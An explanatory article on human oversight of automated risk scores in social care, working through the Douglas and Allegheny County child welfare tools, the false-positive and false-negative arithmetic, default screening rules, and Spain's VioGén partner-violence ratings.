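# Human oversight of automated decisions in social care: why high-risk and low-risk outcomes need a person to check them

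## What is an automated decision in social care, and what does a risk score say?

Social care is the help that public agencies arrange for people who cannot manage daily life without it, and the protection of children who may be suffering harm or neglect. In the United Kingdom, it has two main branches, one for adults and one for children and families. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) lists the elderly, disabled children and adults, young offenders, refugees and foster carers among the people served, and notes that local councils employ most UK social workers. In the United States, county and state agencies mostly handle child protection. More than seven million American children come into contact with those agencies each year because someone has reported suspected abuse or neglect, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated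 Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026).

An automated decision is one that software makes, wholly or in part. The software takes in records or answers about a person and returns a score, a category or a level of funding, and an agency acts or takes no action based on that result. Without the software, the decision would belong to the practitioner, who is the social worker, call screener, supervisor or care assessor with professional responsibility for the case.

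Only a few decisions are involved. When a report about a child arrives, staff decide whether to send it for investigation (which American agencies call screening it in) or close it without one (screening it out), and how urgently to respond. For older and disabled adults, the agency more often decides how much support to give. An assessor finds out what the person can and cannot do, and the agency then sets the hours of help or the amount of money.

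Douglas County, Colorado, a prosperous outer suburb of Denver, is a useful example of the first of these decisions because the builders of its software published their methods in detail. Each morning two or three teams, each with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, review the previous day's reports. About half of all reports come from the police and schools. Before the software arrived, staff screened out 30% to 40% of all reports, according to *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019). Since February 2019, the Douglas County Decision Aide, or Douglas tool, has also given the teams a number from 1 to 20 for each report. The state's computers match names to records overnight, so the number takes a day to produce and isn't used for reports that need an immediate response.

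### Predictions from old records, and rules applied to answers

The Douglas tool is a predictive model. To build one, analysts take many old cases with known outcomes and use a computer to find the weights that best predict those outcomes from what was on file when the report came in. The Douglas analysts had 221,519 records from the Denver area and one neighbouring county, each covering one child in one report from 2015 or 2016. They fitted the model on about 70% of the records and tested it on the rest.

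The finished model uses 460 facts, or predictors, about the child and the other people named in the report. Of these, 218 concern public benefits and 155 concern mostly earlier dealings with child protection. Another 51 give ages and genders. The analysts left race out. The formula is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀))

Each x is a predictor, each b is the weight the computer found for it, and p is the estimated probability of the event. The county uses a version called the lasso, which sets the weights of the least useful predictors to zero, so many of the 460 may have no effect on the estimate.

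The formula does not include what the caller alleged. Twenty-six predictors come from the current report, but they count the people on it and sort them into roles such as victim, sibling or alleged perpetrator. The county stressed in staff training that the score reflects nothing about the allegation. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere. That model was built from about 500,000 past child-referrals, and most of its predictive power came from the family's earlier contact with child protection. *Better Together?* points out that a child with a long history would therefore probably get a high score, even when the new allegation falls short of the state's legal standard for abuse or neglect and should not be investigated.

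A rules-based tool, by contrast, applies rules that officials wrote beforehand. The rules set how each of an assessor's answers counts and which combination of answers leads to which result, and they are the same for everyone. The Integrated Assessment Tool, which has set funding levels for home aged care in Australia since November 2025, is of this type. It makes no forecast that could later prove wrong, but its rules may be bad or the answers may describe the person badly. Faults in a predictive model's result are harder to identify because its weights reflect patterns among thousands of other families, not a written rule about which families are dangerous. Those patterns can hold on average and still mislead about the family being assessed.

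### Advice, defaults and final results

A tool's influence on the outcome depends more on the procedure for using it than on how it calculates the score. The same score can be treated as advice in one county and almost determine the decision in another.

In the weakest form of automated decision, the tool advises and a practitioner decides. Douglas County told its staff that they could screen in a report with a low score and screen out one with a high score. In the *Better Together?* experiment, managers encouraged social workers to consult the tool but did not require them to. English councils often describe their arrangements this way. For example, Stockport Council's *AI and automated tools* promises that an authorised member of staff will review the information and make the final decision whenever automation is involved.

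A tool has more power when it sets a default, meaning the outcome the system records unless a person changes it. The practitioner can still override the default by choosing another outcome, but if the office is busy and nobody acts, the default stands. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since August 2016, attaches defaults to some of its highest and lowest scores, although the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes it as designed to "support, not replace, professional judgment".

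At the most automated end, the tool's result is final. A practitioner may still collect the answers the tool uses, as assessors do for the Australian tool, but cannot overrule the result.

These arrangements are less distinct than their labels suggest. Douglas County's tool is only advisory, yet the county also planned for its intake manager and administrator to review, before the case closed, any high-scoring report that a team wanted to screen out. For low-scoring reports that a team had screened in, it planned a periodic look back. This difference may well be sensible, but it meant that teams were not quite as free to disagree with a high score as with a low one.

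### Reading the number

A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks a person by the estimated chance of a stated future event. The Douglas tool estimates each child's chance of placement, meaning removal from home into out-of-home care, within 24 months of the report. It then sorts the children by that probability into twenty groups of equal size, scored from 1 for the 5% with the lowest probabilities to 20 for the 5% with the highest. A report that names several children takes the highest score among them.

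So a 20 is a position in a queue. It does not mean a probability of 100%, or twenty times the risk of a 1. To find out how likely placement is, one needs the rate of placement at each score, and the rates for the Douglas tool are public. At the time Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of placement within 24 months. For children with scores below 9 the chance was under 5%. (The county has updated the tool since, so the present rates may differ.)

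These percentages are easier to judge as numbers of children. Suppose 2,000 children are spread evenly over the twenty scores, 100 to each, and an agency labels a score of 20 "high risk" and scores of 1 to 8 "low risk". The county did not label scores this way. Each label is a classification, the category a tool assigns to a person. A threshold is the score at which the category changes, along with any action attached to it.

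| Score | Children | In placement within 24 months | Not in placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ("high risk") | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| 9 to 19 | 1,100 | at least 55 | at most 1,045 |
| 1 to 8 ("low risk") | 800 | fewer than 40 | more than 760 |

The middle row assumes that the rate stays at 5% or above from score 9 upwards, which the published figures imply but do not show directly.

Of the 100 "high risk" children, 65 are false positives, meaning that the tool flagged them but the predicted event did not happen. Anyone who took a score of 20 as a forecast that a child would go into care would therefore be wrong nearly two times in three. "High risk" means that the event is more likely than for most other children, even though it probably won't happen. The rate among children with the top score is more than seven times the rate among those with low scores.

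In the low group, the tool makes the opposite error: it fails to flag some children who later go into placement. These children are false negatives. The placement rate in this group is below 5%, but the group has 800 children, so almost 40 of them could go into placement, about as many as among children with the top score. Their scores don't distinguish them from the more than 760 others in the group.

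Forty is the maximum, though, and the true figure is probably much lower. In the county's older records, only 0.3% of screened-in children who would have scored 1 went into placement within two years. If the rate rose in a straight line from 0.3% at score 1 to 5% at score 8, the low group would include about 21 children who were placed. This is a rough estimate from two different sets of records, but it suggests that the number of placed children in the low group is smaller than in the top-scoring group but still well above zero.

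The even spread is an assumption too. Vaithianathan and colleagues set the twenty bands using data from the whole of greater Denver, and Douglas County's families tend to be at lower risk than families elsewhere in the area. A real batch of 2,000 Douglas children would therefore probably have fewer than 100 at score 20 and more than 800 at scores 1 to 8. This would shift some of the later placements back towards the bottom of the scale.

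An agency can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. With "high risk" starting at 20, the tool flags 100 children, including 35 who go into placement, and misses at least 55 others who do. Starting the label at 9 would reduce the misses to below 40, but the tool would flag 1,200 children, and up to 1,110 of those would be false positives. The choice of threshold depends on how bad an unnecessary investigation is compared with a missed child, which the model does not measure.

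Douglas staff saw the score on a screen with the placement rate for that score beside it. In transcripts covering 207 reports, which Eiermann and colleagues studied, caseworkers discussed only the score. One caseworker explained a high score by saying "there's a lot of risk factors".

### Placement as a stand-in for harm

These calculations concern placement, but a child protection agency most wants to know whether a child will come to harm. A database records the date of a removal but not harm that nobody reports. Vaithianathan and colleagues openly call removal a "proxy" for a wider set of bad outcomes. They also tried models of whether someone would report the child again, but settled on predicting removal within 24 months "if screened in".

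This proxy is awkward because the agency and the courts decide whether a child is placed. A child may suffer serious harm and stay at home because nobody found out. Two children in equal danger may fare differently because one has a grandmother nearby who can take them in. A model fitted to past placements therefore picks up the habits of past decision-makers as well as the dangers that led to placement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a paper on language models in public agencies, reports that researchers have criticised child welfare tools on this ground. They say that what the tools predict diverges from the aim of improving children's welfare, and that this results in biased and punitive treatment of families. One review cited in the paper found tools that used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict the risk of maltreatment.

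The Douglas developers tested whether their score tracked harm as well as removal. They looked for children with a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident on file more than 60 days after an earlier report, and checked those children's earlier scores. About 27% of the incidents involved a child who had scored 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale, and only 5.8% involved a child from the bottom quarter. If the score were unrelated to harm, those figures would be about 10% and 25%, so removal is of some use as a stand-in for harm. The test slightly overstates the tool's performance because it took each child's highest earlier score, and children with many reports had more chances to score high.

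The link between high scores and serious harm looks weaker for some children than for others. Across all children, those who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a later fatal or near-fatal case. For Black children the ratio was 1.4, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 3.9, so the data cannot show whether a high score marked any extra danger for them. Yet the same tool passed the developers' test of calibration by race, which checks whether Black and other children with the same score go into placement at the same rate. A score can be equally accurate about placement for two groups but less informative about harm for one of them. The developers advised telling call screeners about this difference.

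Some of the 65 false positives in the table above may therefore have come to harm at home, and others may have stayed out of care because an investigation brought their family help. The 35 children in placement would include any whom the agency removed without good reason. Public descriptions tend to blur the difference between harm and placement. On its page, Allegheny County calls its score an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the tool's developers, the same Auckland group that built the Douglas tool, also trained it on placements.

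### How common such tools are

In the United States, child protection agencies in many counties, including those of most major metropolitan areas, now use predictive scores, according to Eiermann and colleagues. In England, Wassall and colleagues report that 53 of the 152 local authorities were using predictive tools of some kind in 2018, some of them to identify children at risk of abuse or neglect. The London borough of Hackney stopped using a commercial system of this sort after a public backlash, saying that it had not brought the expected benefits. Some predictive tools do not score individuals. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*, from the Department for Education, gives as its example of predictive analytics a forecast of how many care placements a council will need.

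Much of the AI that has reached British social care more recently transcribes conversations and summarises notes rather than predicting anything. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced the first joint guidance on AI for children's and adults' services in England. It lists these uses along with translation and searching long case histories. Its main example is a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the average time for writing up an adult's care assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The announcement gives no figure for the quality of the assessments. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes thousands of social workers and managers using AI tools every day, with recording and transcription prominent among the topics they brought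 to its meetings.

Care providers, the organisations that deliver the help, are often further behind. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) says that many have yet to adopt AI. Others use it for drafting care plans, detecting falls with sensors, and running chatbots. A mistake in an AI-written care plan can affect the help a person gets, even though the plan is not a risk score. The department requires a member of care staff to check each plan for accuracy.

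Nobody seems to have a reliable current count of how many English councils still score individual children or adults. In March 2026, the Department for Education asked councils how they used AI and other digital technology in children's social care. *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) explains that the department asked because the government had "limited information" on the subject.

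## How can a high score lead to intervention without anyone deciding?

In Allegheny County, the software marks most of the highest-scoring reports for investigation, and the investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. A person is formally in charge of every case, but an investigator can visit a family without anyone having judged that the family needs one.

### From the phone call to the label

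In an invented case, a teacher rings the county's hotline about a six-year-old boy who often arrives at school hungry and unwashed. He lives with his mother and his 17-year-old sister.

The call screener first has to work out what kind of report this is. If the teacher had described physical or sexual abuse, the county would have had to investigate whatever the score, according to the Department of Human Services' summary of an evaluation of the tool (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The county has a choice only about reports of a more general risk of harm, which it calls general protective services referrals. These include neglect, which can mean anything from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website. General protective services referrals made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals that the county received in 2017, according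 to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

The screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The county's computers then look for those names in its Data Warehouse, a store of linked records. The first version of the tool drew on 21 sources there, including child protection files and records of publicly funded mental health and drug treatment and county jail bookings. Staff must generate the score, which takes one click, before they finalise a decision.

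Every child in the household gets a score, including children nobody has complained about. The highest score becomes the score for the whole report, as in Douglas County. If the boy scores 8 and his sister, who has a long history with the agency, scores 19, the report scores 19.

According to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024), the high-risk protocol applies if the score is 18, 19 or 20 and at least one child under 16 lives in the household. The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the software sets the screening decision to "screen in". The label doesn't distinguish an 18 from a 20. In the invented family, the two children trigger the protocol only in combination, because the boy's score is too low and his sister is too old.

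The cut-off of 18 dates from the tool's early days. The first version, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, gave each child two scores, one for the risk of placement and one for the risk of being reported again. Staff saw the higher score, but only the placement score could trigger what the county then called a "mandatory screen-in". The department chose that threshold to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. The second version dropped the score for repeat reports, which Allegheny County considered less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect, and added the age condition and the new label. A third version was running by July 2019. The rule for high scores that the department described in 2024 is the same as the second version's.

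It is unclear whether the rule still applies in 2026. On its current web page, Allegheny County says staff use the score alongside their experience and clinical expertise, but it doesn't mention a threshold or a default. On an older page, the county describes investigation as compulsory at the highest scores, which conflicts with the department's account of overrides. The April 2024 description seems to be the latest public statement of the threshold, so it may be out of date.

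### Why a default tends to stand

The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who agrees with the default has nothing more to do, but one who wants to close the report must override the default and justify doing so in writing. In its 2019 answers, Allegheny County DHS called these defaults "nudges" and said it had chosen them because it was concerned that the score would otherwise have too much power.

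This arrangement makes it difficult to tell whether a supervisor considered the case before agreeing. A supervisor who reads everything and concludes that the boy needs a visit leaves the default in place, and so does one who only glances at the label. The software requires an explanation only when the supervisor disagrees, so agreement may leave no evidence of thought.

Workload probably also makes screeners more likely to go along with a high score. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and in 2019 it had 4 to 15 screeners on duty at a time. In a survey early in the tool's use, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Most had a sensible reason, either that they had already searched the records or that the score used the same ones. Even so, screeners seldom responded to a high score with the extra search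 that might have shown it was misleading.

A supervisor also has to think about what happens if the decision turns out badly. Few people outside the family hear about an investigation that finds nothing, but when a child dies after the county has closed a report, everyone involved will go back to that report. In WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021), Erin Dalton, then the department's director, described reviewing serious cases "with a fine-tooth comb" and often finding an earlier call that the county had screened out. If a supervisor had overridden the protocol on that call, the reviewers would find a high-risk label and the supervisor's written reason for setting it aside.

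Staff can also be sued, alongside their employer, for doing too little. WPXI's *11 Investigates* (2026) reported a lawsuit against the county's human services department and two caseworkers. The suit alleges that caseworkers knew of sexual abuse by a foster father and did nothing. It concerns foster care, not call screening.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes public scrutiny of agencies both for harm to children they removed and for abuse tragedies in which they failed to step in. But a screen-in is several steps short of removal, so sending somebody to look will usually feel like the safer option to the supervisor making the decision.

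Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's screeners for a study published in 2022. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary of the study, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They thought their feedback on the tool had little influence. They also did not know which facts went into the score or how much each one mattered, and staff tried rerunning the tool with slightly different details to see what changed the score. It is hard to write a convincing reason for rejecting a score without knowing what produced it. The study is now four years old, and the summary doesn't say how many screeners felt this way, but the department has little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own tool.

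Supervisors do not always follow the default. Under the first version, they screened in 61% of the reports with a "mandatory" flag, against 47% in the category just below, and some of that gap must reflect the higher risk in the top group. The department concluded in 2019 that its nudges had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". Their effect may have grown since. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), by Stanford University researchers, found that screen-ins of children under the high-risk protocol rose substantially with the second version. The county changed other policies around the same time, so the default may not explain the whole increase.

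### What a screen-in sets off

A screen-in commits the county only to an investigation. The investigator who visits the boy's home doesn't see the score. The county withholds it to avoid biasing the investigator, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. In 2019, the department considered relaxing this rule, for instance by giving scores to the managers who decide how quickly to respond and whom to send. In April 2024, the department said that investigators and caseworkers still never saw the scores.

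After the investigation, the county decides whether to open a case and provide services. It cannot remove a child based on a score. A judge must approve removal, and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county in court.

Of the general referrals the county investigated under the first version of the tool, it accepted about 39% for services, and about 9% led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. The acceptance rate was 45% for reports with the "mandatory" flag, so even in the highest category, more than half of investigations ended without the county accepting the family for services.

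Some of those families may have needed help that they didn't get, and an investigator can miss things, so that figure is not a count of unneeded investigations. The later figures are also ambiguous. The Stanford researchers found that, after the second version arrived, the average score of investigated children rose but their chance of acceptance for services fell by 8 percentage points. This could mean that the county investigated more families who did not need a case. But acceptances also fell for abuse reports, which the county must investigate regardless of score, so the researchers thought policy changes might explain at least part of the drop.

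Even an unnecessary investigation means an official visit from an agency that can ask a court to take a family's children away. The department accepts that any system will screen in some of the wrong children, and that this stigmatises them. In 2022, Logan Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants worried that predictive tools widen surveillance and reinforce the agency's role in punishing families instead of supporting them. Allegheny County DHS, in its summary of the study, judged that these concerns did not appear justified. Yet the county's usual measures, case openings and removals, would not capture the distress of a family whose investigation led to no further action.

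An investigation can also bring help. The county used to offer most services only after opening a case, but since 2023 it has offered in-home support, transport and household goods during investigations. In the 2024–25 financial year, 1,759 families received such help and 78% of them never had a case opened, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025). The department credits the early help with preventing those cases, but that is hard to judge without a comparison group. In the tool's first years, when such help was mostly unavailable, about 61% of investigated general referrals ended without acceptance for services.

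The same plan acknowledges that many families reach the agency with unmet needs that don't threaten a child's safety. If the boy's mother cannot afford food and a working washing machine, she needs money or goods, and getting them through an investigator is intimidating. The county's current page on the tool lists services, referrals and "other less intrusive supports" as alternatives to a formal investigation. Defaulting to "screen in" steers staff away from those alternatives.

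### How old records raise a score

A family's chance of reaching the top of the scale depends on how much the county already has on file. In April 2017, about 10% of incoming reports got no score because the records held only basic facts such as age and address. A report without a score cannot trigger the high-risk protocol, however serious the family's problems, although a supervisor can still send an investigator.

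Families who rely on public services have more data recorded about them. The Data Warehouse includes records of publicly funded drug treatment, so a parent who uses a public programme may appear in it, while a parent who pays a private clinic probably won't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports the criticism that presence in such records is more a sign of poverty than of danger, and that the tool therefore puts poor families under extra scrutiny. The tool's designers have answered that using the data may be justifiable because it makes the predictions more accurate. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, who examined the tool in 2023, consider that answer a value judgement that others could dispute.

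Allegheny County DHS gave a more specific reply in 2019. It said that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. The effect depended on who received the service, its type and how recently they had received it. This fairly corrects the idea that every claim for food assistance counts against a parent, but for the other 55% of families, benefits either raised the score or made no difference.

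The second version dropped all public benefits data and most mental health and drug treatment records, but kept child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records. The department said it dropped the data because it had changed too much since the original model was built. However, NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a digest of the Associated Press investigation, lists Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), mental health and substance abuse records among the tool's inputs, so it is unclear how much of this data the current version uses.

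*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) makes the broader objection that, in its consultations and evaluations, the county covered data collection, accuracy and racial disparities but never considered as an ethical question whether signs of poverty should stand in for the risk of maltreatment. Better accuracy would not settle that question. If agencies have removed more children from poor homes partly because the homes were poor, poverty will predict removal very well.

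Earlier contact with child protection creates a different problem, because the agency produces those records itself. The tool counts previous reports whether or not an investigator substantiated them, since both kinds help predict placement. An unfounded report stays in the county's case system for one year and 120 days, and a founded one for five years and 120 days or longer. If the teacher's worry proves groundless and a neighbour rings ten months later, the first report is still on file and may raise the new score. If that score reaches 18, the software will recommend another investigation, even though the boy's care has not got worse. With repeated calls about the same family, old reports can keep raising new scores for years.

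Long histories seem to be one reason supervisors reject the default. The department found that many of the highest-scoring reports involved older children and allegations that did not feel like abuse or neglect to the staff who read them. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers using a similar tool in Douglas County partly attributed their disagreements with the score to its overemphasis on historical data.

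The department did not accept that these high scores were mistakes, because hospital records showed that older children with long histories had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. But it concluded that it should find ways to divert them from child protection to other support. Even when a high score correctly identifies a teenager in trouble, the default response can still send the wrong service.

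One criticism is that a model trained on placements learns the agency's own habits. The department replies that a judge orders each placement after hearing from lawyers on all sides, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. That is true of the judge's decision, but a judge rules only on families the agency has investigated and brought to court, so the agency's earlier choices still affect which children can appear in the data as placements.

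Hospital records are a better defence of the score, since doctors record injuries without regard to the agency's decisions. In the first version's validation study, 0.65% of children with a placement score of 20 had a hospital visit or admission for self-inflicted injury or suicide, against 0.03% of those who scored 1. The score is clearly related to harm. But more than 99% of the top-scoring children had no such event, and the comparison cannot show how much of any one family's score comes from real danger and how much from years of agency attention. When the department considered using the score more widely in 2019, it listed "reinforcing our own system behavior" among the risks.

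The county's general defense is that the old way was worse. Staff had to review records on the family before 2016 too, and they did it inconsistently. By the county's analysis, they screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Those risk levels came from the model itself, so the comparison partly assumes that the model is right. Still, when the county investigated, about half of the highest-scoring children went into foster care within two years, compared with 1% of the lowest-scoring group. The first Stanford evaluation also found no significant increase in the share of children investigated after the county introduced the tool. If the county scrapped the tool, screeners would still review families' records, but they would read the old report, see why a colleague had closed it, and decide how much it should count before any label appeared.

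The number of these records may grow. In its 2025 budget plan, Allegheny County DHS estimated that federal cuts to Medicaid and food assistance could increase neglect-related referrals by 20% to 30% within a year, as more families struggled to meet basic needs. Each referral would then be on file the next time somebody called about the same family.

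## How can a low score lead to no action without anyone looking?

In Allegheny County, the software marks some reports for investigation and others for closure. Suppose the boy in the invented case is eight instead of six, and his family moved to Pittsburgh from another state a few months ago. The county has little on file about them, and the highest score in the household is 3. The call screener sees the words "low-risk protocol" instead of that number. The software has set the decision to "screen out", so nobody visits the family unless someone overrides it.

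### Which reports the software closes

In April 2024, the low-risk protocol applied when the score was between 1 and 12 and every child was seven or older, according to Allegheny County DHS. The county's current page on the tool gives no thresholds, so the rule may have changed since.

The low-risk band is wide, covering twelve of the twenty possible scores. The tool ordinarily displays scores of 10 to 14 as "medium", so a family with a score of 12 and a six-year-old is shown as medium risk. If the youngest child is seven, the tool labels the same score low risk and defaults to closing the report.

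The age condition greatly narrows the band, though. In the Stanford evaluation that Allegheny County DHS published in 2023, the protocol covered 1,741 of the 20,114 children in general referrals over about eleven months, or 9%. (These figures count a child again for each new episode of reports.) Taking the highest score in the household also keeps many families out of the low range.

When the protocol began in November 2018, it required a score of 10 or less and no child under 12. The county widened it in October 2019. The same changes ended a field screening rule for families with four earlier reports that nobody had investigated in the previous two years. Field screening means sending a staff member out to help decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, the county's other field screening had applied only to children under four, so it would not have reached a family under the low-risk protocol.

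Staff did not always follow the default. They investigated 19% of the children under the low-risk protocol, compared with 31% of children who would have met the same conditions before the tool was introduced. They investigated 82% of the children under the high-risk protocol, so they followed the two defaults about equally often. According to the Stanford evaluation, supervisors can override the low-risk default, but Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a blog post about an earlier version of the rule, says screeners could override it without a supervisor's approval.

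A supervisor probably feels much safer closing a low-scoring report than a high-scoring one, because they can cite the low score to defend the decision if something later goes wrong.

### Why the mistakes stay hidden

When the county closes a case by mistake, nobody visits the family or records a finding, and usually nobody complains. The parents have no reason to object, the child may not know that anyone called, and the teacher may assume that someone visited. By contrast, when the county investigates a family without good cause, the family knows about it and an investigator records that there was nothing to find. An older person in Australia whose assessment awards too little help also knows that the help is missing.

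Unless the county checks a sample of closed cases, it learns of a mistake only when somebody reports the child again or the child turns up injured. The department's reviews of serious cases often found an earlier call that staff had closed, but these reviews start only after a child has been injured or has died.

A second report depends on someone outside the family seeing the child. Of the low-risk children whose reports staff closed, 17% were reported again within 180 days. The lack of a further report on the other 83% could mean that they were safe, or that nobody noticed a problem or nobody reported it. Much of the evaluation period fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, when reports dropped and schools were often shut. Every child under this protocol is seven or over, so teachers are probably among the people best placed to notice a problem.

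### What nobody can measure about a closed case

To check a prediction, an analyst needs to know what happened, but the agency's own decision determines which outcomes anyone records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An investigation may lead to a finding, a case or a court order. If the agency closes the report instead, none of those can follow unless a new report arrives.

The first version of the Allegheny tool produced two scores, each tied to a different staff decision. The placement score applied if staff screened the report in, and the repeat-report score applied if they screened it out, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The county has since dropped the repeat-report score, so it now uses a forecast of what would follow an investigation to help decide which families not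 to investigate.

The Stanford researchers also had to judge the two decisions by different tests. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 180 days. The second test therefore counts a screen-out as accurate even if the child goes on suffering unnoticed, and as wrong if a neighbour reports the child again out of spite.

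Simple arithmetic shows how much is missing. Call a child "in need" if an investigation would have led the county to accept the family for services. The share of low-risk children in need is then:

share in need = (share investigated × rate among the investigated) + (share closed × rate among the closed)

Staff investigated 19% of these children, and the county accepted 16% of those for services. They closed the reports on the other 81%. Writing u for the unknown rate among the closed cases gives:

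share in need = 0.19 × 0.16 + 0.81 × u

If none of the closed cases involved a child in need, the total is 3%. If the closed cases were like the investigated ones, it is 16%. The true figure is probably between the two, because staff presumably chose the more worrying reports to investigate. If they chose badly, it could be above 16%.

Removal rates differ in the same way. Within 180 days, courts had removed about nine of the 339 low-risk children whom staff investigated, and about four of the 1,402 whose reports staff closed without investigating. This is partly because staff chose the right cases to investigate, but also because courts normally remove a child only after someone has looked into the case.

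Abuse reports partly avoid this problem because the county must investigate all of them, whatever the score. The Stanford researchers' tables include 433 children in abuse reports who fell into the low-risk group. The county accepted about five of them (1.2%) for services, and about two were in placement within 180 days. If the closed general referrals resembled these, the share in need would be about 4%, close to the bottom of the range.

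That is encouraging evidence for the tool, but abuse and neglect reports differ. The county accepts a much smaller share of abuse reports for services at every level of risk, and neglect may require long-term help more often than a single allegation of violence does. Acceptance for services is also the county's own judgement of need.

Hospital records are a better test of the scores because they do not depend on the agency's decisions. Child Welfare Monitor describes a 2020 study in which the tool's designers calculated scores for 47,305 children reported between 2010 and 2016, mostly before the tool existed, and matched the children to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The rate of abuse-related injuries was 0.2 per 100 in the lower-scoring half and 2.0 per 100 in the top 5%. As a check, the designers also compared cancer treatment, which should be unrelated to the score,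 and found no difference.

Although low-scoring children are injured at a tenth of the rate of high-scoring children, they still account for many injuries because there are far more of them, as with placements in Douglas County. Among 10,000 children, the lower-scoring half would contain 5,000 children and about ten abuse-related injuries. The top 5% would contain 500 children and also about ten such injuries. Hospital records also leave out children who are hungry or frightened but not hurt, and abuse injuries that doctors mistook for accidents.

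### When little on file means a low score

These averages cover families the county knows well and families it barely knows. For families it barely knows, a low score may reflect missing information more than safety.

A predictive model can give a low score because a file is empty. A predictor that counts earlier reports is zero when the agency has none on record. That could be because nothing happened, because something happened in another state, or because nobody reported it. In each case, the formula multiplies the predictor's weight by zero, so the predictor adds nothing to the estimate.

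Douglas County's tool ignores the current allegation, so the allegation cannot make up for a family's missing history in the score. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers there expected low scores for families without a history. When one report scored 1, lower than the team had expected after reading it, they attributed the score to "probably no history".

In another case, a child was physically injured in an altercation with their mother. The family had a record, but one caseworker reasoned that without it the score "would be a 1", because the injury itself did not count. Nobody recalculated the score to check. The caseworker also got one detail wrong, because the earlier record concerned criminal justice, which the Douglas tool does not use.

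A score can also miss recent changes in a family's life. One team discussed parents whose divorce might have set off alcohol and drug problems. The only relevant item on file was a drink-driving charge, and a caseworker guessed that the score was "probably low" because the tool could not "catch" what had happened since.

Low scores did little harm in these discussions because the county told teams to reach an initial view before looking at the score, and by then they had read about the injury. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the low-risk label comes with a decision already filled in. Allegheny must investigate abuse reports whatever the score, which would protect the injured child but not the eight-year-old whose teacher describes hunger and dirty clothes.

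If his report were closed without an investigation, the file would also lack details that an investigator might record, such as an empty fridge, a mother's depression or a violent boyfriend. Closing it would add only one more report to the family's history, so the next score may still be low.

### Low ratings in Spanish policing

The best-documented cases of people dying after a low rating are in policing, not social care. Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer it again. An officer answers questions (35 in one 2022 case) about matters such as weapons, threats and controlling behaviour, and the software returns one of five ratings, from negligible to extreme. A woman with a higher rating may get police patrols and access to a shelter, while one with a lower rating may get mainly follow-up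 calls.

The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The Interior Ministry would not disclose the women's ratings. The newspaper found ratings for 98 of them in judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, and 55 of those were negligible or low. Nobody outside the government knows how many of the others had such ratings. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reported that the auditing group Eticas proposed a free, confidential audit in 2018, but the ministry did not approve it.

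More than half of the 98 deaths followed a low or negligible rating, but 83% of active cases had such a rating in 2024. Women rated medium or above made up 44% of the deaths and only 17% of active cases, which would make them nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings. The ratings therefore did distinguish women at higher risk to some extent. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different years and police protection may have saved some of the women with higher ratings.

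The ministry objects to judging VioGén by these deaths. It says that some happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner, and that killings are too rare to predict accurately. It also credits the system with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. But less extreme harm was fairly common, with about 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reporting that they had been harmed again.

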